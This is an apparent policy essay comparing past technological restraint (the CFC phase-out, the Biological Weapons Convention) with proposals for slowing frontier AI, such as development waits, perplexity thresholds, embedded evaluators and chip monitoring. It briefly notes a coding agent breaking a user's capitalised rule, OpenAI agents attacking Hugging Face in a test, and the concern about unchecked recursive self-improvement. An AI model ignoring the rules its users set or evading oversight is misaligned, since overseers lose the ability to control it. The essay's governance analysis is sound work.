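| About 1980 | Cut back its research on substitutes and helped organize an industry group against further rules |
| September 1986 | Supported an international limit, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
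| Early March 1988 | Told three US senators that the evidence did not justify keeping its 1975 promise |
| March 24, 1988 | Said it would stop making CFCs, nine days after a scientific panel reported wider ozone losses |

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, after DuPont had supported a limit on CFCs but before it decided to stop making them. The governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later decided to end it almost entirely.

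Better evidence and business interests both helped change DuPont's mind. CFCs provided only about 2% of its sales, and it was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes. It also expected the United States to tighten its own rules, and preferred a treaty that would bind its foreign competitors as well. Amodei wants a law for a similar reason. But DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, while Anthropic has no comparable business to fall back on.

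The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and later stopped selling to them. Poorer countries that joined got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, which suggests that an agreement can survive strong commercial interests if countries gain more by joining than by staying out.

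Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018, scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Even if a factory was hidden, anyone with the right instruments could detect its gas in the atmosphere, but training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the air.

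### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own program in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for biological ones. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

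The Soviet Union expanded its program soon after signing and hid much of it in an organization that appeared to do civilian research. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned much more when a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

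Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet program. In the 1990s, negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It doubted that inspectors would catch a determined cheat, and worried that they would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defense laboratories. AI companies raise the same worry about embedded evaluators exposing their secrets.

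The ban still did some good, since most countries seem to have obeyed it and few people openly defend such weapons. But a country that feared for its survival could not safely rely on it. When cheating could be decisive, each side needs a way to check on the other.

### Were the other technologies as tempting?

Grace lists many more technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She thinks human cloning and genetic changes to babies could make countries more competitive, yet countries barely pursue either, and few have made any explicit agreement about them. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace takes these cases as evidence that people make real choices about technology.

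Her list also includes restraint that may have done harm. She says US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. This is strong evidence that a society can hold back something valuable for decades, but it also suggests that a pause is not always the careful choice.

Most of these technologies offered much less than AI does. Nobody expected human cloning to earn a trillion dollars, and a strep vaccine would not help an army defeat its enemies. Nuclear weapons are a better military comparison. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, which is a success for restraint. But the countries that already had the weapons mostly kept them, and the United States and China already have advanced AI.

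Grace partly answers the point about profit by arguing that a technology that would probably destroy its builders would be worthless to them, so they would have no economic reason to build it. This is the case in the earlier example where the companies bear so much of the harm that each holds back whatever its rival does. But this reasoning would restrain companies only if their executives believed the danger was that high, and Amodei, for one, believes that companies can build AI safely.

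### How AI compares

AI resembles the successful cases in some ways and the failed one in others.

| | DNA experiments | CFCs | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few players | Yes | Yes, among producers | No, many countries could try | Yes, for now |
| Can outsiders see it? | Partly, through grants and publications | Yes, in the air | Hardly | Chips and power, but not research |
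| Substitutes | Other experiments | Other chemicals | Other weapons | Existing models, in part |
| Agreed danger sign | No, so scientists estimated the risks | Loss of ozone | None needed for a complete ban | No |
| Penalty | Loss of grants | Loss of trade | A complaint that a veto could block | Depends on the country, and weak in the United States |

Of the conditions that help restraint hold, AI best meets the one of having few players. About five companies matter most, far fewer than the laboratories and factories that governments supervise in other industries. That number may grow if training becomes cheaper or if companies keep publishing strong models that others can build on.

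Existing models are a partial substitute for stronger ones. A company that stopped building stronger models could still make its existing ones more reliable, and many customers would be glad to pay for that. DuPont's customers only wanted their refrigerators to stay cold, which a different chemical could do, but a customer who wants an AI system to discover a drug may need a model that doesn't exist yet.

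The missing danger sign is a bigger problem, because people in the threshold experiments stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the danger began. AI companies have tried to supply one with if-then commitments, such as Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, says these promises are often vague and have little justification. He still thinks companies should make them early and revise them as they learn, because the research needed to justify them properly could easily take decades.

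Asilomar supports his approach, since the biologists made rules before they knew how dangerous their experiments were and corrected the rules later. But NIH, not the laboratories, decided when to relax the guidelines. If companies can revise their own promises, they may relax them because a rival is catching up rather than because they have learned more about the risks.

It is also unclear whether officials have the power to punish anyone. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog discussed a claim that the US government could already require companies to pace AI development, with little time to prepare. One objected that "there is no law that lets anyone do this". The Commerce Department's brief restriction on Anthropic's models in June shows that officials can already impose some limits, but requiring every frontier company to slow down for years would need a firmer legal basis.

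### The proposals of November 30

On the same day, Amodei and OpenAI each published a plan for limiting advanced AI. Amodei outlines a law, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests principles for a shared standard. As a result, neither plan is ready to enforce, but their designs can still be compared.

| Proposal | What it restrains | Who checks | A way around it | What happens to a company that breaks it |
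|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's risk assessments and tests | Training, using and releasing new frontier models | Government agencies or licensed testers | Doing the paperwork without looking hard for problems | Officials can block the model |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Using a much stronger model to build its successors | An agency, with help from embedded evaluators | Describing other research as safety work | Congress would have to set the penalty |
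| Amodei's capability thresholds | Models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | A qualified agency | Understating what a model can do | Officials can block training or use |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The same use of new models, for less time | Mostly Anthropic | Describing other research as safety work | Mainly damage to its reputation |
| OpenAI's limits | Progress beyond agreed levels of capability | Nobody named | Gaining abilities that the measure misses | Nothing specified |

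Amodei's risk assessments would start before release, so they would have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though they might not have predicted the attack. Diario TI reports that testers would look at biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every AI rule. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states "should be free to go further in most areas". Both points make the plan harder to dismiss as an attempt to protect Anthropic from stricter rules, although its October draft did look like one.

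Zvi supports requiring risk assessments but doesn't know how to write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. A company can answer every question on a form and still avoid the experiment most likely to reveal a problem. An independent audit would help if the auditor could demand that experiment and someone had the power to act on a bad result.

### How a wait would limit speed

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no people involved. This concern is more pressing than a year ago. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has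 rated its GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for self-improvement.

If each new model must wait 90 days before it helps build the next, a company can complete at most about four generations a year, however quickly its AI works. A 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would do little to stop a rapid chain of improvements. Constantin reports that Anthropic calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer. It could at least show how much a wait disrupts ordinary work.

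The wait limits how often a model can help build its successor, but not how much better the successor is, so six large steps could be more dangerous than 26 small ones. This is why Amodei also wants thresholds, which would let an agency stop a model that is too capable for its safeguards.

A company might try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much more capable" model. The law would need to measure progress from a fixed starting point, so that small improvements added up. It would also have to define safety work, which Anthropic's staff can begin as soon as the company approves a new model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

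Tech Trenches, whose writer uses coding agents every day, compares the 14-day wait to a file of instructions that an agent may ignore. One of his agents broke a rule he had written in capital letters. He says that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". A hook is a program that automatically blocks a forbidden action. Anthropic could apply this to its own staff by programming its computers to block the use of a new model for capability research until the 14 days were over. Someone could still mislabel a project, but doing so would leave a record that an evaluator could check.

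### What embedded evaluators can do

Evaluators inside a company could make most of these rules easier to enforce. In September, Amodei described their job as checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express. They would also report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. With enough access, an evaluator could confirm a 14-day wait by seeing which model a research team was using and when.

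A supervisor can find a violation and still fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. For the same reason, an evaluator at an AI company would need to report to someone who could quickly order a halt.

Who hires the evaluator also matters. Bank supervisors work for the government, so a bank cannot replace one it dislikes. An AI company that chooses its evaluators and can end their access gives even honest ones a reason to avoid annoying it. Amodei's proposed law would reduce this problem by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators.

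Evaluators can inform the public only if they can publish what they find. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it could show readers only part of its evidence. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic withheld much of it for commercial reasons. This may have been a fair compromise, because companies will show evaluators little if they fear that everything will reach their rivals. But it means that readers, including rivals deciding whether to slow down, have to trust METR's judgment.

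Evaluators and penalties work better together. Suppose a company could gain $5 billion by secretly skipping a wait and had a 25% chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If evaluators raised the chance to 80%, a fine of just over $6.25 billion would be enough.

### A limit based on predicting text

OpenAI proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and says companies should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new level. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling this "a high-level idea" and saying "the details will matter a lot".

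OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, the text-prediction score it has begun to publish. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the idea on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. As a model reads a passage, it estimates the chance of each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The higher the chance it gave the token that actually came next, the better its score. Pachocki gives the scores as logarithms. Assuming they are natural logarithms, as is usual, each can be converted into the chance the model typically gave the right token.

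| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical chance given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The OpenAI model that began to produce major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

These differences look small, but Pachocki argues that important new abilities appeared along the way. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could quickly make many discoveries about pretraining, much as it recently did in mathematics, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers.

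Pachocki admits that companies' scores are hard to compare and don't measure progress outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. He adds that nobody cares about predicting text for its own sake. The best possible score is also unknown, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that limit, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability.

The last problem would make it hard to space the limits sensibly. Suppose the best possible score were 0.60. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 and GPT-4 scored 0.91, so GPT-4 closed about a fifth of the remaining gap. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would improve the score by less but close more than a third of the remaining gap.

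Progress outside pretraining is an even more serious problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. In that time, models learned to reason through long problems and became far more useful. A limit based only on perplexity would have captured little of that progress. OpenAI wants to use other tests as well, and the limit would have to rely heavily on them.

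Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at guessing the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which could not have done most people's jobs. OpenAI's first principle is about how smart AI becomes relative to people, so applying it requires a different measure.

Comparing companies may be easier than Pachocki suggests. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text, with OpenAI's permission, and it scored 0.819. Both companies divide text into tokens the same way, so their results are comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies that divide text differently could measure prediction per byte. Zvi adds that Anthropic may be unable to publish a score before December 14 because of legal restrictions after its share sale.

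An agreement needs more than a shared measure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The November 30 statement says the first threshold should depend on monitorability, or how well people can monitor what a model is doing, but doesn't answer the other questions.

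OpenAI complains in the same statement that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Publishing its scores helped with this by giving rivals useful information. But a company that wanted to look slower than it was could publish the score of an older model, so someone would have to check which models it had trained.

### Promises that depend on others

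Companies could also promise to hold back on the condition that the promise binds them only once enough others have made it. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. A country could sign without worrying that it would be bound almost alone.

This removes much of the risk of going first. In the earlier two-company example, each company got 20 if both raced and 47 if both held back. Suppose each could sign a contract to hold back that took effect only if the other signed too. A company would lose nothing by signing if its rival refused, and both would get 47 if the rival signed. Signing makes sense even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as someone enforces the contract, because otherwise each company would sign and then race.

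Deciding how many companies are enough is harder. If all five frontier companies had to sign, any one could block the agreement. But if four were enough, each might wait for the other four to sign and then benefit from their restraint without holding back itself. The Montreal Protocol needed trade limits for this reason. For AI, governments might refuse to buy models from companies that stayed out, or chipmakers might have to supply companies that joined before those that didn't.

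Anthropic made a promise of this kind in June, when it offered to slow down if others verifiably did so. Scientific American reported that the company planned to spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work. But the offer didn't specify which companies had to join or how long the slowdown would last. A more useful offer would include both, as well as who would check compliance, so that rivals could simply sign. They would probably have to make their promises to a government rather than to one another, because of antitrust law.

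Governments could use the same method. Congress could pass a 90-day wait that took effect only when China adopted a comparable one, which would answer the objection that American companies would be slowing down alone. But it would also let China decide whether American companies had to wait.

### Counting chips and watching power

Chips are a convenient point of control because very few companies make the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Large data centers are also hard to hide. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment.

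A government could start by recording who buys advanced chips and where the chips go. Zvi says Amodei supports several bills on chips, including one on chip security. The original 2025 version of that bill would have required exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. A government could also require companies that rent out computing power to report customers who use a very large amount. These records would give inspectors a list of places where someone could train a frontier model.

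Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. The company would keep records of its training, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched them. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a company secretly used 2% of its 100,000 chips to train a forbidden model, inspectors who examined 100 chips would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that was involved. If they examined 200, the chance would be 98%.

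These calculations cover only the chips inspectors know about. A country could make its own chips or smuggle them in, and a company could rent chips abroad. Diario TI reports that new American limits on such rentals led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia. Governments can evidently interrupt the supply of new chips quickly, but finding chips that have already disappeared is much harder.

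Better methods would also weaken any limit on computing power. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a company could do with 10^26 operations what had taken 8 × 10^26 three years earlier. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would eventually cover ordinary companies and universities. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Zvi, who posts as Tenobrus, thinks a limit on perplexity would work better than one based on computing power alone.

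Companies also use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and develop new models. A pause on very large training runs would be fairly easy to check, because a run that occupied tens of thousands of chips for weeks would be easy to notice. The 14-day wait would be almost impossible to check this way, because a new model might help its developers find a better training method using a small fraction of the company's chips, which would look like any other work from outside.
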